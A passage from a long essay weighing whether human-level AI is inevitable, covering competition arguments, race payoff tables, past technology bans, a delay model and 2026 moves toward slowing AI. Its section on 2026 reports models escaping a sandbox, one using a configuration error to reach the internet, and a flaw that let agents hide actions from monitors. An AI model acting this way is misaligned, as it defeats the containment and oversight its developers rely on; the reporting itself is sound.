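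A successful proof would probably also have to address inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some patterns over others. No method is best for all possible data, but a method whose preferences suit the data can learn quickly. The networks that learned to label photographs, for example, had a design well suited to natural images. Neerlandistiek (2024), an online magazine for Dutch studies, reported on a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a design, and it is not yet known whether they can find ones that suit human behaviour.

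Children learn to behave like the people around them within about twenty years, from far less data than Dr. Ingenia could collect. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children inherit brains that already favour human ways of thinking. But that inheritance is an inductive bias, so at least one set of biases makes human behaviour learnable. Engineers might still never find a set that works as well in a machine.

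Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. A 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* still cites their paper to support the claim that AI systems cannot approximate human thinking in a reliable and general way. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable, and he accepts that engineers may never discover the right inductive biases.

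## The case that competition will bring it about

Nobody has proved that human-level AI is impossible, and if engineers can build it, only a disaster, a lasting loss of interest or active prevention would stop them. *We Aren't Sure If (Or When) Artificial Intelligence Will Surpass the Human* (Hurt, 2022) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who called it "pretty inevitable" unless humans wipe themselves out first. He named no other exception, which implies that people will neither lose interest for good nor stop each other. The usual argument for this is that anyone who gave up the technology would fall behind competitors who did not.

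### Why a ban might only change who builds it

The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that Vinge first made the argument from competition in his 1993 paper. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding such advances by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

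The argument is stronger because it applies to every advance, not just the last one. A government that wanted to stop short of human-level AI would have to forbid some improvement that is useful in its own right, such as a program that writes better code. If each step is worthwhile on its own, research could reach the human level without anyone aiming for it.

Vinge applied the same reasoning to safety rules. He thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. He believed people could not prevent a singularity, but could set its initial conditions and perhaps make it less hostile.

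Vinge's argument works best against a ban in one country, because that country's rivals can keep working on the technology. If every country able to build human-level AI joined the ban, there would be no "someone else" to build it unless one of them cheated. Vinge assumes one would, and whether he is right depends on what a country could gain by cheating.

### What continued research would reach

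Bostrom (2009) makes an argument in *The Future of Humanity* that does not depend on competition. His Technological Completion Conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease," people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

This condition is about research as a whole, so it would still hold if governments banned AI research but allowed other research to continue. The conjecture would still imply that people will become able to build human-level AI. Bostrom's reasons are that researchers might reach the same capability by an indirect route, or that general progress might make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Suppose that training a human-level system would cost $10 billion today and that the price of computing halves every two years. After forty years the same training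 would cost about $10,000, and a ban would have to restrain far more people.

A ban also has to hold forever, because a single successful builder is enough to defeat it. A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century, but less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries.

Bostrom does not claim that the conjecture is certain. It would be false if some technology that physics allows were too difficult to develop however long people tried, or if people could develop some important technology but never did, even though research continued. A permanent ban on human-level AI would be an example of the second case, so citing the conjecture as evidence that no such ban can last assumes the conclusion. The evidence has to come from the reasons for the conjecture, such as falling costs. Bostrom adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it, so the conjecture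 could be true in a world without human-level AI.

### Curves that rise and curves that level off

Kurzweil bases his confidence on the long record of technological growth. Fisher and Severini explain that under his "law of accelerating returns," each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. But each builds on those before it, and Kurzweil thinks that successive curves get steeper and together produce exponential growth. If every new technology improved performance tenfold before it stalled, and a successor took over every ten years, performance would rise a thousandfold in thirty years. Kurzweil traces this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a singularity in the mid-2040s, which he has called humanity's "destiny."

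Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used, objects that anything growing under competition eventually meets a limit, as an animal population does. He thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

We can't tell from early data whether growth is exponential or follows an S-curve, because the two start out almost the same. A quantity that begins at 1% of its ceiling and roughly doubles in the first year reaches 7.5% after three years on a standard S-curve, compared with 8% on an exponential. After seven years, it reaches 56% on the S-curve and 128% on the exponential.

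One of Modis's own forecasts shows how hard it is to predict where an S-curve will level off. In 2005 he fitted one to the growth of internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population. By the time Fisher and Severini wrote, the figure in the United States was about 92% and still rising. Modis had called his forecast notional, but this should have been an easier case for his method than technology as a whole, because a share of the population cannot exceed 100%, while nobody knows the maximum for technology.

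People who extrapolate exponentials have also been wrong. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction, and he later extended it to thought. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Even if Modis is right about the shape of the curve, his objection counts more against a singularity than against human-level AI. Progress could level off well above the human level, and we can't tell from a fitted curve whether it will. Neither kind of curve shows that people can't stop progress. Computers improved for decades because companies kept paying for better ones, and the trend alone doesn't show what would have happened if they had tried to stop.

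### Inventions with several inventors

The history of invention suggests that technology does not depend mainly on the choices of a few brilliant people. Kelly (2010), a writer on technology, cites at least six men who claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. He infers that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs, give more examples in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical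 telephones. The essay also quotes the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought independent discovery so normal that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

These inventors shared a scientific culture, so Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for over 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. The Aztecs had no iron tools or carts, so the match was far from complete, but the similarities are hard to explain by imitation.

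Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. They take the short delay before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 as a sign that inventions follow quickly once the necessary conditions exist.

Cases of simultaneous invention are good evidence that no single inventor or company is indispensable. If Hall had given up chemistry, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. They are much weaker evidence that people cannot act together to refuse a technology, because nobody was trying to prevent aluminium smelting or the telephone. The cases also leave out technologies that people could have developed but never did, since those have no inventors to count.

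### How rivalry selects technologies

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, proposed a mechanism linking the existence of a technology to its use, which he calls "military–economic adaptationism". He explained it in a February 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. To the old saying that technology merely opens a door, he added that military and economic competition forces people through it.

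The process resembles natural selection. Most groups can ignore a new technology until one group uses it to gain an advantage. The others then either adopt it too or lose resources to that group. This can happen even if nobody wants the overall result. A country might prefer a world without some weapon and still buy it because its neighbour has one.

Dafoe thinks the scale of analysis matters a great deal. Historians who study one company or one town find that people argued over a technology and shaped it, and these historians are often right. But over many decades and across many rival states, competition may remove the groups whose choices left them weaker. One village can decide to do without tractors, but this has little effect on how the world grows food.

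Research on how technology spreads offers some support for this. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states makes leaders more willing to adopt policies that speed up the use of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion by other countries. They also note that states overwhelmingly rely on technology invented abroad. Their argument is therefore mainly about how countries respond to technology that already exists, but human-level AI has to be built before anyone can copy it.

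Dafoe's mechanism likewise starts to work only after some group has taken up the technology, which is a small assumption when there are many groups. If twenty groups each had an independent 10% chance of building human-level AI, the chance that at least one would build it is 88%. With two groups, it is 19%. Rivalry therefore makes arrival more likely when many groups have the money, chips and skill to build it.

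### A future already written?

Barnett and colleagues combine these arguments to reach a very strong conclusion, that "humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever people choose now. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but cannot keep it from reaching the bottom.

Countries have restricted some technologies, but according to the essay, such attempts fail when a technology gives its users quick and overwhelming advantages. Nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do much the same job. Nuclear weapons have no comparable substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Restrictions on human cloning are consistent with this rule because any competitive advantage from cloning would take decades or centuries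 to appear.

The essay also describes failed attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but its restrictions collapsed within five years. These examples show how hard it is to control a technology that already exists, but they don't show whether governments could have prevented its invention.

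The rule is difficult to test because, if people refuse a technology, a defender can say its advantages were too small or too slow. To avoid this, someone would have to measure the advantage before knowing whether people refused. The rule also makes the case that human-level AI is inevitable depend partly on the dispute over an intelligence explosion. A machine that led quickly to superintelligence would give its owner an overwhelming advantage, but one that only matched an average office worker might not.

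In a reply, Cosmos Institute calls the essay's belief in inevitability closer to faith than to a law of history. The institute accepts that technological forces are powerful, but argues that people have steered technology before and could do so again. It recommends building an AI equivalent of renewable energy, a competitive alternative that keeps people in control. This proposal would use competition to direct AI development, but would not necessarily prevent human-level AI.

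Kulveit's more basic objection is that the essay ignores how humanity's ability to coordinate could change. Humanity coordinates poorly at present, but he thinks the trend is towards a civilisation that acts more intentionally and could choose which technologies to develop. Better coordination could also help a permanent ban last. If the yearly risk of the ban failing started at 1% but shrank by a fiftieth each year as institutions improved, the ban would have about a 60% chance of lasting forever. Kulveit has not shown that coordination will improve this much or soon enough. But Barnett and colleagues claim that the future is fixed, so they need a reason to think that coordination won't improve enough in time.

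Some leaders of AI companies have also said that the technology cannot be stopped. Fisher and Severini report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the coming future as "unstoppable" in a 2021 essay. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later became head of Microsoft AI, argued in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* that exponential growth in technology will continue and be almost impossible to control. Fisher and Severini find his explanation unclear, because he sometimes treats the growth as a property of technology itself and sometimes attributes it to demand, production costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. The difference matters because governments can change incentives.

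In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) describes the path to transformative AI as already laid out ahead of the people working on it. This is a narrower claim, since someone can see a path and decide not to take it. All three men have helped lead this work, so their statements are good evidence of what AI companies intend, but much weaker evidence of what governments could prevent.

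### A race between two powers

Whether rivals can hold back depends on what each would gain and lose. Suppose two countries or companies each decide whether to build human-level AI without knowing what the other will do. The table gives three possible sets of payoffs for one of them, and the other's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. Higher numbers are better.

| Outcome | A lead is worth having | A lead is not worth having | A race is ruinous |
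|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| It builds alone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Only its rival builds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If a lead is worth having, each power does better to build human-level AI whether or not its rival does. A power gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back if its rival holds back, and 2 by building and 1 by holding back if its rival builds. Both therefore build and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Vinge's argument depends on it.

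The result changes if a lead is worth less than mutual restraint. If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint has an average payoff of 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and building has an average payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is therefore better when p is above one half. At 60%, restraint averages 2.8 and building 2.6, but at 40%, restraint averages 2.2 and building 2.4. Two powers that trust each other will both hold back, and neither will have a reason to change its mind, but if they distrust each other, both will build even though each would prefer that both held back.

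Trust becomes harder to maintain as the number of rivals grows. Suppose a single builder is enough to leave everyone else behind, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back. With six rivals, the chance that all hold back is 53%, so holding back is still slightly better than building. With seven, the chance falls to 48%, and building is better.

The payoffs in the last column make a race ruinous, but they do not lead both powers to hold back. Each power does best by doing the opposite of what it expects its rival to do, so the stable outcome is that exactly one of them builds human-level AI. Fear of a race is therefore not enough to prevent human-level AI if building it alone remains attractive.

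Repeated decisions can also make restraint worthwhile when a lead is worth having. Suppose the powers choose again every year, and if either builds, the other will build in every later year. A power that breaks the truce gets 4 once and 2 a year from then on, while a power that keeps it gets 3 a year. Keeping the truce is better if the chance that the contest continues for another year is above one half. This only works if each power can detect the other's project and respond in time. If the first to succeed gains a permanent advantage, the other has no later round in which to punish it.

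### What decides the payoffs

Rivalry makes human-level AI inevitable under some of these payoffs but not others, depending mostly on how much better it is to build alone than for everyone to hold back. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. If so, a lead would be worth almost any risk. But *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), which discusses the remark, likens AI more to electricity or the combustion engine than to a particular weapon. *Engines of Power* likewise argues that general-purpose technologies affect military power differently from narrower inventions such as nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. If countries need years to put AI to use across their armies and economies, a rival that starts late may have time to catch up. This makes a short lead less valuable, but it also makes it more harmful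 for a country to go without AI permanently.

The value of a lead also depends on whether the builder could control what it built. Vinge's picture of governments that keep building AI in deadly fear is plausible if each fears that its enemies will use AI against it. But if they fear that the machine would destroy whoever built it, being the only one to build it would be no advantage, and they would have a reason to stop. For all of them to stop, they would have to agree about the danger, since a government that thought it could control the machine might still build it.

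On the other hand, everyone might be better off with human-level AI than without it. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring great wealth and medical cures that extend billions of lives. If they are right, each power's payoff could be 5 when both build and still 3 when both hold back. Human-level AI would then be likely even without rivalry, because nobody would want to hold back.

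AI may not have to reach the human level to give its owner most of the advantage. Barnett and colleagues argue that machines which replace workers will beat tools that assist them. A person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone present. That is a good reason to expect companies to automate cleaning, but a cleaning robot does not need to understand contracts. Many specialised machines could replace most workers without any of them matching a person across the range of intellectual work. Competition would favour human-level AI over these machines only if one general system were cheaper or more capable than many narrow ones. It would also have to cost less to run than the people it replaced.

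The remaining facts are how many builders there are and how easily they can watch each other. As long as human-level AI requires enormous data centres, few organisations can attempt it, and a project is hard to hide. If the cost fell as far as in the $10,000 example, thousands of groups could try, and inspectors would be unlikely to find them all.

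## The case that people can decline to build it

Competition discourages people from giving up a useful technology, but they have sometimes done so anyway. Someone who expects them to give up human-level AI too can still fully accept Chalmers's first premise. They only have to deny that human-level AI is inevitable in practice, because people who know how to build it might not want to, or might be prevented from doing so.

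### How strong the pressure to build is

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the world pursues hardly any of the technologies open to it, contrary to the common picture of technology as a path it has to follow. Some machines, such as one that spreads caviar on roads, have no value to anyone, and she puts AI that would probably destroy its makers in the same category. Somebody might build such AI by mistake, but no economic force pushes people to do so. The comparison only works if the builders agree about the danger, and they may not, whereas the caviar machine is obviously useless.

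People have also held back technologies that would be worth a lot of money. Grace lists nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human genetic engineering, among others. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Technologies can also be delayed without anyone objecting to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think, although penicillin was eventually developed.

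Vinge argued that a country which forbids an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first. Grace's best counterexample is human genetic engineering, which could make a country more competitive, yet countries with very different cultures have all avoided it without any explicit agreement. She thinks people often coordinate this way. Hardly anyone eats sand, because hardly anyone wants to, and almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, because it would look odd. Stigma and similar local laws could likewise discourage AI research in many countries without a world government. She also analyzes race games like those in the previous section and finds that the players often have no clear reason to race.

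She suspects that people who worry about AI treat every force as having either no effect or unlimited effect, so they call a regulation worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project. This seems right as a criticism of how people judge delay, since a few extra years could be very valuable. But human-level AI will arrive if even one project succeeds, so small gaps in regulation matter much more here than in most areas of policy.

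Grace writes that people probably won't avoid AGI permanently, and that any delay is "probably finite by default". She argues for slowing down, so anyone who believes people can refuse permanently needs further evidence.

### Resisting technologies worth trillions

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three of them, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from his work.

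One technology that people have held back is geoengineering, here meaning cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost only $1–10 billion, but climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments. Another is nuclear power. Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. The last is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that doing without them lost $1–10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives.

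Social norms accounted for much of the restraint in all three cases. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but gives them little credit for approving something good.

Nuclear power also bears on the argument that falling costs will eventually defeat any ban. Technologies usually get cheaper as people build more of them. From about 1970, regulation and protest reduced the number of new nuclear plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. High costs then discouraged further building. A ban on large AI systems might similarly slow the fall in their cost. But chips would keep improving for other uses, and AI Impacts is very unsure how much limits on the sale of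 AI would hold back research.

The group's main doubt about its own evidence is whether anyone could have captured the value at stake. The benefits of a cooler planet would go to everyone, and a vaccine maker could not charge for all the lives an earlier vaccine saved. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Norms can also collapse. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold in two years.

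A more basic difficulty is that Heninger's cases mostly concern how widely people use a technology. Italy runs no nuclear power reactors, for example, but France runs dozens. Human-level AI arrives once anyone builds it, so cases in which people refused to take a first step are better evidence.

### Three refusals

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into another. Some of them feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with this "recombinant" DNA, and as far as anyone knows they did. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that were stricter for experiments they judged more dangerous. The feared accidents did not happen, and American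 authorities soon loosened the rules. By 1982 they had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria. The moratorium delayed a few experiments for about seven months but did not prevent an industry from growing out of the technique.

Human cloning is a much better example of lasting refusal. In 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then outlawed the cloning of human babies. Almost thirty years later, nobody has shown that they cloned a person, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Safety is one reason, because most cloned embryos die. Many people also find the idea repellent, and cloning offers most parents little that other fertility treatments do not.

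A less encouraging example, which Grace mentions, is a scientist in China who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos that became babies. A court sent him to prison, but the babies had already been born. Punishment may deter others, but it does not undo the first success, which is what matters for human-level AI.

The history of biological weapons shows how a government can cheat on a ban. President Richard Nixon ended the American weapons programme in 1969. His advisers doubted that a country with nuclear weapons needed biological ones, and they feared that American research would help poorer countries make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, took effect in 1975 and has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly expanded its programme, which came to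 employ tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

| | Recombinant DNA | Human cloning | Biological weapons | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | Low | Fairly low | Moderate for a state | Very high, but falling |
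| Visibility | Low, though scientists publish | Low until a birth | Low | High for data centres, low for new algorithms |
| Who could try | Many laboratories | Many laboratories and clinics | Dozens of states | A few large companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Expected profit | High, and mostly compatible with safety rules | Low | Low for nuclear powers | Very high |
| Result | Seven-month pause | No confirmed case since 1997 | Wide compliance, with about two decades of Soviet cheating | Undecided |

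AI development is easier to police than biological weapons development because it is more visible and involves fewer builders. A government can hide an anthrax plant inside a vaccine factory much more easily than it can hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. Experience with human cloning also suggests that a ban can hold even when many people are able to break it, because many laboratories have had most of the necessary skills for years.

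The comparison with AI is weakest on profit. Nobody gave up much money by not cloning babies, and Nixon gave up a weapon that his advisers did not want. Barnett and colleagues could fairly say that both cases fit their rule, since neither technology offered a quick and overwhelming advantage. Biologists paused work on a very profitable technology in 1974, but only for seven months. None of the three is therefore a clear case of people permanently refusing something that would have made its builders rich and powerful. There may be no such case because people can't refuse such a technology, or because few technologies have been both so profitable and so frightening.

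### Delay and prevention

A simple model separates delaying human-level AI from preventing it. Suppose that, while work continues, human-level AI has a constant chance h of arriving each year, and people have a chance d each year of abandoning the work for good. If neither happens, the next year starts from the same position. The eventual chance of arrival, P, is therefore

P = h + (1 − h − d)P

which gives P = h/(h + d). With h at 3% and d at 0.3%, P is about 91%. If h and d are equal, P is 50%, however small they both are. To bring P down to 10%, people would need to make d nine times as large as h.

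A pause sets h to zero for a while. The table starts with h at 3% and d at 0.3%, which are illustrative values, not estimates.

| | Arrival within 30 years | Arrival eventually |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 58% | 91% |
| Ten-year pause at the start | 43% | 88% |
| Ten-year pause, with d at 3% during the pause | 33% | 67% |
| No pause, with d at 3% throughout | 42% | 50% |

A ten-year pause and a tenfold rise in the chance of permanent abandonment each lower the chance that human-level AI arrives in the next 30 years by about 15 percentage points. But the pause alone barely changes the chance that it ever arrives, while the higher chance of abandonment cuts that almost in half. A pause makes a lasting difference mainly if people use it to build the institutions or the public opposition that would make permanent abandonment more likely.

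The model favors the case for refusal because it assumes that nobody ever reverses an abandonment. Suppose h and d are both 3%, but people who have given up the work have a 1% chance each year of resuming it. If this process continues indefinitely, human-level AI is certain to arrive eventually, unless the chance of a reversal keeps shrinking. But the average wait is about 133 years, compared with 33 years if people never stop. For everyone alive today, that delay could be almost as good as prevention.

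The model's assumption that h stays constant is less realistic. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, h may be higher after it, and developers could make up some of the lost time.

### Proposals for a prohibition

In October 2025 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The statement's website lists 71,390 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the early signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter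 about AI safety. In the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

The signatories want a prohibition that could be lifted if certain conditions were met. It would not cover human-level AI, so a company could build a machine that did intellectual work as well as an average person and still comply. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that American lawmakers, including Senator Bernie Sanders, went further in September 2026 with a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the industry. That ban would also start above the human level, and it would apply only in the United States.

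Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, have proposed an international agreement that would in practice cover human-level AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues are mainly worried about superintelligence, but they want to stop before AGI can automate AI research because they fear that superintelligence would quickly follow. Someone who expected no intelligence explosion would have less reason to stop so early, so beliefs about the singularity can affect the arrival of human-level AI.

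Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other states would join, some of them under pressure. Members would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. For comparison, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Members would also locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored building.

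These limits complement each other. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Someone secretly running sixteen of them at half that speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about two weeks to reach 10²².

Limits on chips alone would not be enough. Grace quotes an objection from Yudkowsky that restraint by the most powerful builders only postpones the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. Scher and colleagues take this seriously, citing an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ operations would match one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the start. After a few more years, inspectors might have to monitor home computers. The coalition would therefore also restrict research on AI algorithms,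 which Scher and colleagues think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments would check on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

This plan avoids the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, since its members would not have to take each other's word. But it is much more intrusive, and a new algorithm is easier to hide than a data centre. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would restrict useful research and could give authoritarian governments new powers, though they think the race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. They also accept that secret state projects or countries that refuse to join might cause the agreement to fail.

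They want the halt to last until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, potentially for decades. In the model above, that is a long pause that might fail early, not a permanent abandonment. If the conditions for ending the halt were never met and governments kept enforcing it, the effect would be the same as a permanent halt. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

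### What AI companies did in 2026

Neither the bill nor the agreement was in force by early December 2026, but companies and governments took several steps that give some idea of how willing people are to hold back.

| Step | Date | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | July | Tools for slowing AI if necessary |
| OpenAI's training pauses | August and September | Short stops to improve safety and security |
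| Dario Amodei's two essays | September and November | Slower development, eventually by law |
| White House accord | September | Internal controls and audits, no slowing |
| US–China dialogue | September onwards | Communication about risks, no slowing |
| Anthropic's training delay | November | Slower release of one generation of models |

OpenAI halted some of its most advanced training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. It moved resources to safety at the same time, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. It resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

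During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it repaired the weaknesses they found. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the resulting changes, which include training environments with no internet connection. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. The two organisations had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI did interrupt expensive work, but it did so to make that work safe enough to continue.

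Anthropic's record is mixed. Semafor reported that in February it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the argument from competition. But in November Anthropic postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Its chief executive, Amodei, said that no accident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January, according to UA.News. Smaller experiments continued. If human-level AI had a 3% chance of arriving each year, stopping all AI research worldwide for six weeks would take about a third of a percentage point off the chance that it arrives by a given date.

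### Calls to slow down

People in the AI industry have asked for more than companies have done alone. On 28 July, more than 1,300 employees of the largest AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to work with other countries on tools that could slow AI development if necessary, according to *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* (2026) in the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung. On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

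Grace guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most important AI company leaders of the danger would produce a decent slowdown. September's endorsements came close to testing that guess. Eleven weeks later, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, there were no new laws or real enforcement, and models were still becoming more powerful. The leaders may have been less convinced than they sounded, or each may have been waiting for the others.

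An antitrust lawsuit filed in California in September added another obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. ChinaTechNews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind of illegally agreeing to slow down at the expense of paying customers. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) also covered the case. Whether or not the plaintiffs win, companies now have a legal reason not to coordinate too closely, though a law requiring all of them to slow down would remove that reason.

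Amodei asked for such a law in a second essay on 30 November. He suggested mandatory audits, government power to block the training or release of dangerous models, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. If a company now needs six months for each generation, and the pause adds to that time, progress would slow by a quarter to a third, so an advance that would have taken ten years would take 13 to 15. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", since large companies could afford to comply and small ones could not.

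Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal the same day. They want shared limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Such limits presuppose that machines will pass the human level. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely, Ya Libnan reports. Chalmers thought the most likely kind of defeater was a loss of motivation, and these employees are the closest example within the industry. There is no sign yet that their employers will follow them.

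### What governments did in 2026

The American government has shown little interest in slowing AI. On 29 September six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a review by a committee of each company's board by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies have not promised to stop if an audit uncovers a reason to do so.

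Talks between the United States and China matter more for a prohibition, because Scher and colleagues' plan needs both countries to lead it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the American treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi also called for the two countries to make sure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

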